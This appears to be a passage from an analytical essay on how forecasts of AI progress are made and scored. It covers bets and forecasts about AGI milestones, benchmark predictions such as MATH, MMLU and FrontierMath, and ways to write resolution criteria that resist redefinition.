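Marcus has not changed his criteria here, since he named the tasks in advance, bet money on them and appealed to the same list when Astra came out. However, the list works differently as a test for AGI than as a bet. According to AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage offered eight passes as strong evidence that a system is general. Failing to reach eight is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because a machine could do most jobs better than people without ever writing anything worthy of a Pulitzer. ARC-AGI-3's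 makers, by contrast, treat only a low score as decisive.

The bet also allows different systems to do different tasks. Brundage could win in 2027 with a writing system, a coding system and a mathematics system, even if none of them was general. Marcus used a stricter rule when he predicted that "no single system" would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, as quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*.

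His statement that no AI had done any of the ten tasks may be wrong about the one on converting proofs, since Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is at least a step towards it. Whether that work is enough depends on how the judges interpret "arbitrary". Formalising one famous proof does not show that a system can formalise any proof picked from a library.

Victor Taelin, a programmer, took the opposite approach and defined AGI narrowly enough to make it easy to check. Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that the company HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025, where AGI meant an algorithm as good as Taelin at proving theorems in a proof assistant. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the forecast as false. Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 was harder to judge, and the same review rates it "mostly false" because AI was far better at some things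 than at others. Taelin's definition is easier to apply, but it has little to do with generality, since a program that could only prove theorems would have met it.

### The mathematics olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagree about how suddenly AI will advance, made forecasts about a much clearer milestone than AGI, which was an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO is an annual contest for secondary-school students that publishes its problems and medal thresholds. In February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

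For the second forecast, Christiano committed to a procedure for choosing the hardest problem before seeing the problems. It would be problem 6, except in years when the subjects of problems 3 and 6 suggested that problem 3 would be harder.

AI models met only one of the two milestones at the 2025 contest. They reached gold but all failed problem 6, as Cotra recalls in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Both men had thought gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability that the other had. Someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky's view on this question about twice as much, a modest shift based on a single event.

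Christiano and Yudkowsky had no money at stake, but traders on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* bet play money on which of them would be right. In early 2025, before that year's contest, two traders argued over whether a new OpenAI model could settle the question by scoring gold on the 2024 problems. One said it could, provided that the model had never seen those problems, and suggested that Christiano and Yudkowsky might declare the matter settled "at least in spirit". The other pointed out that the terms required an AI built before the contest it sat. Each trader's reading apparently suited their own bet.

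Both traders could find support in the original forecasts. Christiano had specified an AI built before the contest. Yudkowsky had said he stood by his number for the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", because he didn't want the result to depend on a rule about publishing the AI's code. An AI built in November 2025 that could solve unseen olympiad problems would fit Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's.

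Christiano ended the argument by restating the 2022 criterion and ruling that only the 2025 contest now counted. This stricter reading favoured the forecaster who had given gold the lower chance, but it matched what Christiano had written three years earlier, and he made the ruling before anyone knew the result. Neither forecaster asked for new terms. The pressure to loosen the milestone came from a bystander who had bet in the market.

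The market's rules were riskier than the forecasts because it would resolve as yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Yudkowsky could in principle have settled it in his own favour, though nothing in the discussion suggests that he tried.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

Most public forecasters have no opponent to hold them to their terms. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes predictions and grades them itself a year later. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine. Some are quite exact, such as the prediction that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without a new model. The full text of another is "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI.

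The graders will have to choose a definition in 2027, when they already know which ones would make them right. The prediction had come true before the year began by Huang's standard, but it will almost certainly fail by Cotra's, which requires a self-sufficient AI population.

The report has sometimes loosened its predictions when grading them. It once predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. A later edition broadened this to "acquires or builds" and counted it as a hit. In 2021 it predicted that certain image-recognition models would match the record accuracy with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It counted this as a hit based on a model that scored 89.53%, below the record of 90.88%, and had about a fifth of the parameters.

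These two generous grades make little difference overall. The report counts 33 hits among 69 predictions, or 48%, and marking both as misses would lower that to 45%. It also gives some of its own predictions low grades, including five partial hits and three misses among its ten predictions for 2026. But a one-line forecast about AGI is much easier to grade generously than a forecast about parameters.

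Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how much room for interpretation remains even with careful wording. In January, Cotra described ten tasks that AI might do by the end of the year, giving five about an 80% chance and five about a 20% chance. Cotra judged their status as of 13 August with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol, and Planned Obsolescence gives the results.

| Task | Chance given | Status in August |
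|---|---|---|
| Play a game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO | 80% | Done |
| Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | 80% | Probably done |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | Close |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue | 20% | Ambiguous |
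| Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not yet |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Not yet |
| Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | 20% | Not yet |
| Make an excellent text game with ten hours of play | 20% | Not yet |

The forecasts imply that AI should do about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. By August it had done two, or as many as five on a generous reading of the doubtful cases. The olympiad task was the easiest to judge, because several AI systems got full marks from a contest that has its own markers.

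The mathematics paper was the hardest milestone to judge. AI agents had proved or refuted more than a dozen open questions that summer, and Cotra at first thought the milestone had clearly been met. When Cotra said so on X, several people replied that an AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper itself. The forecast's wording was "write a paper", and Cotra conceded that AI writing was poor enough for the task to remain undone at the end of the year. But Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, and concluded that the milestone felt "beaten in spirit".

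Cotra's looser reading made the forecast look worse. For an event with a 20% chance, the Brier penalty is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so a forecaster who only wanted a good score would have insisted on the exact words. Cotra may have cared more that AI was advancing faster than expected. The forecast's wording supported the critics, and a forecast should be judged by its wording. Two forecasts, one about proving a publishable theorem and one about writing it up, would have avoided the dispute.

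The birthday party forecast was unclear for another reason. It was about what AI could do, but the only available evidence was what people had chosen to do with it. Fable guessed that an AI had organised a party somewhere and nobody had reported it, while Sol thought it hadn't happened. Cotra suspected that an agent could do it if someone put enough effort into the setup and spent more than a children's party is worth.

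Cotra estimated that AI was reaching these tasks 30% to 50% faster than the January forecasts had implied, but did not raise the chance of more extreme milestones by the same amount. One reason is that the tasks had to be easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. A forecaster who writes only clear milestones may therefore see AI reach them early, while work that is harder to define, such as organising a wedding, takes much longer.

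## Forecasts scored against fixed numbers

Some forecasts are scored against a fixed number, such as the best AI score on a named mathematics test on 30 June 2022. Later opinions about intelligence can't change whether these forecasts were right, which makes them a useful comparison group for forecasts of AGI or HLMI. Most results have been above the forecasts, sometimes far above, although the forecasts from one survey of people who follow AI closely were much more accurate. If redefinition caused most forecast error, results should have landed above and below the fixed-number forecasts about equally often.

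### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. One benchmark, MATH, which Steinhardt's group had built, contains problems from mathematics contests. Another, MMLU, contains multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two covered video and deliberately distorted images. Steinhardt compared the first forecasts with the results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

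| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which may explain part of the MMLU miss but doesn't explain the MATH one. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought it very likely that the MATH result of 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

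Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published it a day later, the best score on record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. One score on one date is therefore weak evidence of bias in either direction. The MMLU miss doesn't depend on this timing, and neither does a forecast of the 2026 MATH score that Steinhardt bought from the group Samotsvety for about $2,500. A score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group gave AI only about a one-in-four chance of scoring higher in 2026 than it already had in 2022.

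Some forecasters did well the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well, but the MMLU result again fell far outside the range given by Hypermind's forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarises the experiment as showing that experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. This fits the first year but is too broad for the second.

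Even these numbers depended on rules about what counted. The 69.6% came from a paper that also included a method scoring about ten points higher, but that method's training data broke the contest's rules. GPT-4 reached 84.3% soon after the deadline by running code, which the rules treated as using a calculator. Scoring the forecasts against either figure would show a larger underestimate.

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to results that AI later achieved.

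| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters had overlooked Google's MATH result when they first answered. Their initial 95th percentile forecast for 2024 was 55%, barely above what AI had already scored. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but not by enough.

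General caution about technology can't explain these errors, because the tournament's climate forecasts were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. All four AI outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so the misses are not independent.

How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it was made. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked Metaculus about the best score by 2025. The page shows a result of 94.8% and a crowd forecast of 95%, but that was the crowd's last forecast before the question closed. In 2022, the median XPT expert expected 80% for 2024.

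### The expert panel's forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected forecasts since June 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the panel's experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also has 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public.

One of the panel's first questions was about the best score on FrontierMath, whose unpublished problems take mathematicians hours or days. The question covers the three original difficulty tiers but not the harder fourth tier. The best score was 19% when the panel began. Murphy and colleagues give the median forecasts, and Todd reports the result for 2026.

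| FrontierMath | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Median member of the public | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Actual | 40.7% | 94% by September 2026 | |

The first miss was modest, since the median expert had given a one-in-four chance of a score above 41.3% at the end of 2025, which put 40.7% within the expected range. The second miss was much larger, because the median expert had given only a one-in-four chance of a score above 93% at the end of 2030, and AI reached that level more than four years early.

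Part of the second miss may come from a change in the test. Digital Applied (2026) reports that a new version of FrontierMath corrected 135 problems and removed 12, and that scores then rose across the board. LEAP's rules call for a test on the original problems if the benchmark changes like this, so the official result for 2027 could be lower than 94%. But scores on the old version were already far ahead of the forecasts. The results in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* imply that GPT-5.4 Pro solved about half of the problems in the three tiers in early 2026, close to what the experts expected for the end of 2027. It solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. That difference is small enough to be chance, so access to solutions probably doesn't explain the result.

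People betting on the hardest tier made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% by the end of the year. By mid-June the best model had scored about 88% on the corrected problems, and the market's rules allow scores on that version. In September OpenAI reported 97.6%.

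The panel also forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards.

The score came from only 15 problems, so it is weak evidence of five years of progress in a few weeks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 about once in twenty attempts. The forecast was also for the highest score by any model, so a lucky result from any one of them could raise the answer. Todd puts the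 score at 53% by the end of 2025, well above the institute's figure. Even the lower figure shows that the experts were too cautious, but not by how many years.

The panel's error is easier to trace for METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which respondents read that the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was still below the forecast, but most of the expected rise had already happened with over seven months of the year left.

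Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months means doubling every seven months. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo had adopted by then, the horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours. In their longer forecast, the experts gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. That implies a much sharper slowdown, because eight hours is only about one and a quarter doublings from 3.4, so each doubling after the end of 2026 would take between two and three years. The experts may have good reasons to expect this, but the slowdown has nothing to do with what counts as a task or as intelligence.

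### A survey that got benchmarks about right

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast a set of numbers for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
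| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI reasonably concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks, but four of the five results were above the forecast, two of them by more than twelve points. The exception was SWE-bench Verified. The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted too high a score on this benchmark, 85% by mid-2025, whereas AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives the actual score as 74.5%. Faulty problems in the benchmark may have held scores down. Epoch AI doubted this because it put the error rate at 5–10%, but OpenAI's audit found faults in about 16% of the benchmark.

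Respondents underestimated revenue by the largest proportion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion in annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve), which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. That growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated starting figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue actually grew almost five-fold.

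People can interpret a question differently even when its answer is an exact number. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, forecast $17 billion. In a review for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes misreading the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which did come to about $17 billion. The misreading didn't affect the forecast, because Cotra had multiplied the survey's starting figure.

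Respondents' largest proportional error was overestimating, by more than a factor of three, how many Americans would name technology as the country's top problem. People who follow AI closely may have assumed that others would start to do the same.

### Why the studies differ

The AI Digest survey and LEAP both asked for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. The AI Digest's median was 40% and the LEAP experts' was 31%, although the experts answered about half a year closer to that date. Since the benchmark and date were the same, the difference probably comes mainly from who answered. The AI Digest recruited respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Few of LEAP's economists or policy specialists were likely to be following new models as closely as they did.

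The starting figures also differed. About two-thirds of the AI Digest's respondents answered after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the claimed FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. LEAP showed its panel Epoch AI's own measurement of 19%. This difference could explain up to about five points of the nine-point gap.

Accuracy also depends on how far ahead people forecast. The AI Digest asked about a single year, and the LEAP experts' error on FrontierMath was much smaller for 2025 than for 2027. If someone assumes too low a growth rate, the error compounds each year. A survey with only one-year questions will therefore make its respondents look more accurate than one with five-year questions. The length of the forecast can't be the whole explanation, though, because the LiveCodeBench forecast failed within weeks.

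The measures were also at different stages. SWE-bench Verified was already at 71.7% after o3, which left little room to exceed forecasts, while LiveCodeBench Pro had plenty of room because the best models were solving one problem in 15. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Some LEAP respondents reasoned from this curve but misjudged where AI was on it. One argued that the fastest progress on FrontierMath was over, even though the best score was 19% and the steep part of the curve was probably still to come.

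### Todd's review of eighteen months

In his October 2026 review, Todd argues that almost everyone, himself included, had underestimated AI over the previous year and a half. Of the five formal forecasts he checked, three outcomes were within his range, and in the other two AI progressed much faster than he expected. Other people's revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two had passed that by July. Even *AI 2027*, an unusually aggressive scenario, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

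He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure whether it would stay fast, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read scores on a linear scale when he should have used a logarithmic one, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects another two points will forecast 6%, but if the score keeps doubling it will reach 8%.

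This is good advice for low scores, but it fails near the top because nothing can double from 60%. A better scale there is the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of problems solved. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, and so does going from 90% to 95%. Between April and December 2025 the FrontierMath score rose from 19% to 40.7%. If AI had repeated that rise over the next eight and a half months, the score in September 2026 would have been

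- 62%, measured in percentage points;
- 67%, measured in odds;
- 87%, measured on Todd's logarithmic scale.

The actual score was 94%, so changing the scale would have reduced the error but not removed it. The rest of the error arose because AI improved faster than before, because the corrected problems made the test easier, or probably both.

Todd's conclusion is somewhat too strong because he scored several forecasts before their deadlines. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but couldn't yet have proved too high. This biases his tally towards underestimates, although the forecasts that had come due, such as those for the end of 2025, were also mostly too low. He also finds that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that readers should have expected events the leaders predicted within six months to take six to eighteen.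 Some of the leaders' best-known predictions are hard to score this way. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Whether that was nearly right depends on what someone counts as "almost all things", so the prediction doesn't belong in the comparison group.

Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd agreed with them at the time and credits them for it. Their errors were mostly about what AI could do and what people would pay for it.

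### What the scores can and can't settle

Across Steinhardt's first round, the XPT and the AI Digest survey, AI did better than forecasters expected on 11 of 13 measures of capability. This count slightly overstates the evidence for bias, since MATH and MMLU appear twice and two of the 11 misses were tiny. Even so, redefinition can't be the main cause of these errors. Nobody made MATH easier after 2021, and dropping or correcting a test explains only some of the later misses. People underestimated progress even on fixed measures, so if forecasts of AGI also turn out to be too late, underestimation alone could be the reason.

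Ideas about intelligence can still affect a forecast of a number. Murphy and colleagues quote a mathematician on the panel who doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics, because they are "linguistic pattern-replication machines" and advanced mathematics needs conceptual creativity. Hofstadter made the same kind of mistake about chess. Each had a theory of what the task required, and AI then either did the task another way or had more of the required ability than they thought. Both made their forecasts before AI had succeeded at the task, so they were not explaining away a success.

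The scores are much weaker evidence about forecasts of AGI. Epoch AI found that, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, since respondents were about right on benchmarks, AI is naively on track for their median HLMI date of 2030. That doesn't follow if those with later dates predicted the benchmarks just as well, because evidence that both groups expected equally can't favour either group's date. Similarly, in the XPT, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to how likely they thought a global catastrophe was.

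Two people can predict the same benchmark scores for next year but disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has publicly argued that AGI is several decades away. Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to doing everything people do. When forecasters disagree about how far AI is from a threshold, a change in how someone defines that threshold could easily go unnoticed.

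Reports of the AI Digest survey define the threshold differently. Epoch AI gives the usual definition of high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task and so seems to include physical work. AI Futures Project describes the same answers as being about every cognitive task. A forecaster who expects robots to lag behind on physical work could give dates years apart for the two definitions.

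LEAP's question about AGI is more detailed but depends on human judgement. The system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The milestone is reached when more than half of the panel agree that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gives this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does, expects it in 2050. A footnote in the same post describes the system as beating the top human performance, which is a stricter standard than beating 90% of professionals.

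When a panel's vote decides whether AGI has arrived, a change in definition can affect forecasts before it happens. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who also works on LEAP, describes checking whether the official definition of a self-driving car might change before a question resolves. If it might, he says, "we're forecasting two things". Similarly, forecasters who expect the panel to raise its standard for AGI should predict a later date, even if they expect rapid progress on every benchmark.

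LEAP can partly test for such a shift because it surveys the same people more than once. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, it asked respondents to rate AI's impact by 2040 against that of earlier technologies, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This is a vague question about impact, and the changes are small, but if respondents had kept raising their standards as AI improved, their ratings should have risen less or fallen. Asking for both an AGI date and a benchmark score in every round would be a stronger test.

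## Writing resolution criteria that survive redefinition

Before anyone makes a forecast, question writers can settle most of a milestone's definition by dating the wording, storing the test and naming the judge. Each remedy prevents some kinds of change but not others, and several have already failed in practice.

### Freezing the wording and the test

The easiest remedy is to publish the full wording with a date, log every later edit in public, and open a new question whenever an edit could change the answer, so that earlier forecasts stay tied to the earlier text. A public log would make it harder to loosen a prediction while grading it, as the State of AI Report did when it changed "acquires" to "acquires or builds". But people could still read the same words differently, and a test could still fall out of use. Anthony's tests for weakly general AI have stayed the same since 2020, but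 his question remains unresolved because hardly anyone has a reason to run them.

A benchmark can change while keeping its name, so freezing the wording of a question that relies on one is not enough. The writer should also store the tasks, answers, scoring program and test software, and specify the settings. Giving only the benchmark's name leaves much unspecified, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

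Storing a test also preserves its mistakes. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By 12 June, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the group had dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, and 338 problems remained. If the original answer key is wrong for a third of the problems, a system that solved every problem correctly would score about 67%. LEAP's rules keep the original version, so its median expert forecast of 75% for the end of 2030 could prove too high even if AI could solve every problem.

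A better rule would let reviewers remove broken problems but not add or replace any, and would hide from them which systems had solved which problems. This takes expert time, and the remaining problems may be easier or harder on average than the full set.

Open mathematics problems offer a way to avoid answer keys. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 problems from 652 on a list of open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Nobody has to judge whether a proof is convincing, although people still have to check that the Lean version of a problem matches the original. Once anyone publishes a solution to one of the 68, later systems may have had access to it. The $300 budget will also buy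 more computing as prices fall, so a forecast of the score is partly a forecast of prices.

### Fallbacks, several measures and economic quantities

A question that depends on a prize should specify what happens if the prize ends. The Metaculus question about the Loebner silver medal had no workable substitute, and its five forecasters never received a score. But "the successor benchmark" is a poor fallback, because the successor is usually harder, as it was for the ARC Prize. It is safer to close the question on the day the test ends and score forecasters on their predictions up to then. For example, someone who gave a 70% chance that a chatbot would win the medal by 2024 was wrong, even though nobody can know what would have happened by 2031.

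Using several measures protects a question against the loss of one, as long as a system doesn't have to pass them all. Suppose a milestone has four tests, and each has a 90% chance of still being in use when AI can pass it. If these chances are independent, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that all four tests survive and a 95% chance that at least three do. Requiring only three passes out of four therefore removes most of the risk that an obsolete test will keep the question from resolving, but it also lets a system qualify while failing a test that someone considers essential. Marcus and Brundage accepted this drawback when they set their threshold at eight tasks out of ten.

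Economic quantities, such as the growth rate in Cotra's definition of transformative AI, avoid arguments about intelligence. But growth also depends on laws, prices and how quickly companies adopt new tools, so a system that could do most jobs might have little effect on output for years. Economic questions also need careful wording. The AI Digest's revenue question, for example, had an outdated starting figure and used the word "annualised", which is easy to misread. A question about GDP should name the statistical release that will resolve it, since agencies revise their figures.

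Questions about automation can hold the work constant instead of the money. For example, the writer could ask how many fewer hours of human work it would take in 2035 to produce everything people produced in 2023. New occupations and new ideas about what counts as skilled work wouldn't affect the answer. However, finding the answer would require a research project, and two honest teams could reach different figures.

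### An index that links old and new tests

Replacing a benchmark interrupts the record of progress, because a score of 50% on a new test can't be compared with 90% on an old one. The Epoch Capabilities Index makes the scores comparable by using systems tested on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) sets out the original method, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version.

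The first step is to collect scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324, covering about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because the method needs overlap.

The second step is to assume a relation between ability and scores. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. If *p* is the expected score,

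ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α*(*C* − *D*).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty but different slopes. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI, so the same jump in score represents much less progress on ARC-AGI.

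The third step is to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once. Ho and colleagues did this by least squares, and Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method that also gives a range of plausible values for each model. The last step is to choose a scale, which Epoch AI does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

To see how the link works, suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 0.1, and model B scores 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one. By the formula, B is ten points above the old test's difficulty and ten points below the new test's, so the new test is 20 points harder. Now suppose model A takes only the old test, model C takes only the new one, and both score 50%. C is then 20 points more capable than A, which is the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, even though A and C have no test in common.

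Forecasts of the index don't fail when a benchmark is saturated or withdrawn, and the index doesn't falsely suggest that a gap never closes. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024.

However, the index can move without any change in AI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that new results can shift the index values of old models, because all the scores are fitted together. In one Epoch AI table, GPT-5 nano at its high reasoning setting had a value of 138.81, and in a later table GPT-5 nano had 141.11. The settings may explain part of the difference, but 2.3 points is about two months of progress at the recent rate. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models had done well on them. And if someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the method would give it roughly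 double the weight.

A single number also hides differences between abilities. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides the index into four and adds human baselines. Models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. In summer 2026, the best models were just reaching the level of skilled generalists on agentic tasks, and had probably passed average people but not experts on fluid intelligence. The answer to "When will the index reach human level?" therefore depends on the ability and the human group. Some dates are also uncertain because four of the ten runs of the analysis led to a second solution, which moved them by anything from a few months to years.

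Under the rules of Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, the resolver must use the latest official scores if Epoch AI changes its method. If the scores "change their meaning", the resolver may adjust them or declare the question ambiguous, so the outcome can depend on judgement. Epoch AI publishes its code, according to its *Overview*, so the question writer could save a dated copy of the code and the benchmark list and add only the new models' scores. A simpler safeguard is to divide the best model's lead over GPT-5 by GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude Fable 5, which scores 162.48, the result is 0.62. A change of scale wouldn't affect this ratio, though a change of benchmarks would.

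### Panels of judges

Judges can handle cases that no written rule anticipated, which is why Anthony's question and the 2025 contract between Microsoft and OpenAI both provided for panels. LEAP's question about AGI also depends on a majority vote of its own panellists.

The definition is more specific than most because it limits running costs and requires the system to be commercially available. The Forecasting Research Institute also set the human standard at 2025 performance, so the standard doesn't rise if AI tools make professionals better at their jobs. But anyone judging the question in 2050 will need a record of how well lawyers and accountants worked in 2025. Without stored samples of that work, panellists will have to rely on memory or compare the system with professionals working in 2050.

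The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI has arrived, and experts gave that only an 80% chance. On that assumption, they put a 25% chance on a date before 2039 and a 75% chance on one before 2065. Superforecasters also gave agreement an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 20% chance of agreement by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

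Even this is a forecast of a vote. For any given year,

P(vote) = P(AGI) × P(vote if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(vote if no AGI),

where "AGI" means that a system meets the written definition. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of such a system by 2045. She expects the panel to recognise one 90% of the time and to announce one wrongly 10% of the time. Her answer should be 0.54 + 0.04, or 58%. Now suppose she comes to expect panellists to grow stricter, so that they would recognise a real one only half the time and would announce one wrongly only 2% of the time. Her answer falls to 31%, although she hasn't changed her mind about AI at all. A reader who sees only the two answers would think she had become much more pessimistic about the technology.

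Other surveys ask about opinion with fewer safeguards against redefinition. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*, 45% of respondents thought it likely that there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, and 49% thought it unlikely. To answer, respondents had to predict at once how the technology would develop, how AGI would be defined and what scientists would think.

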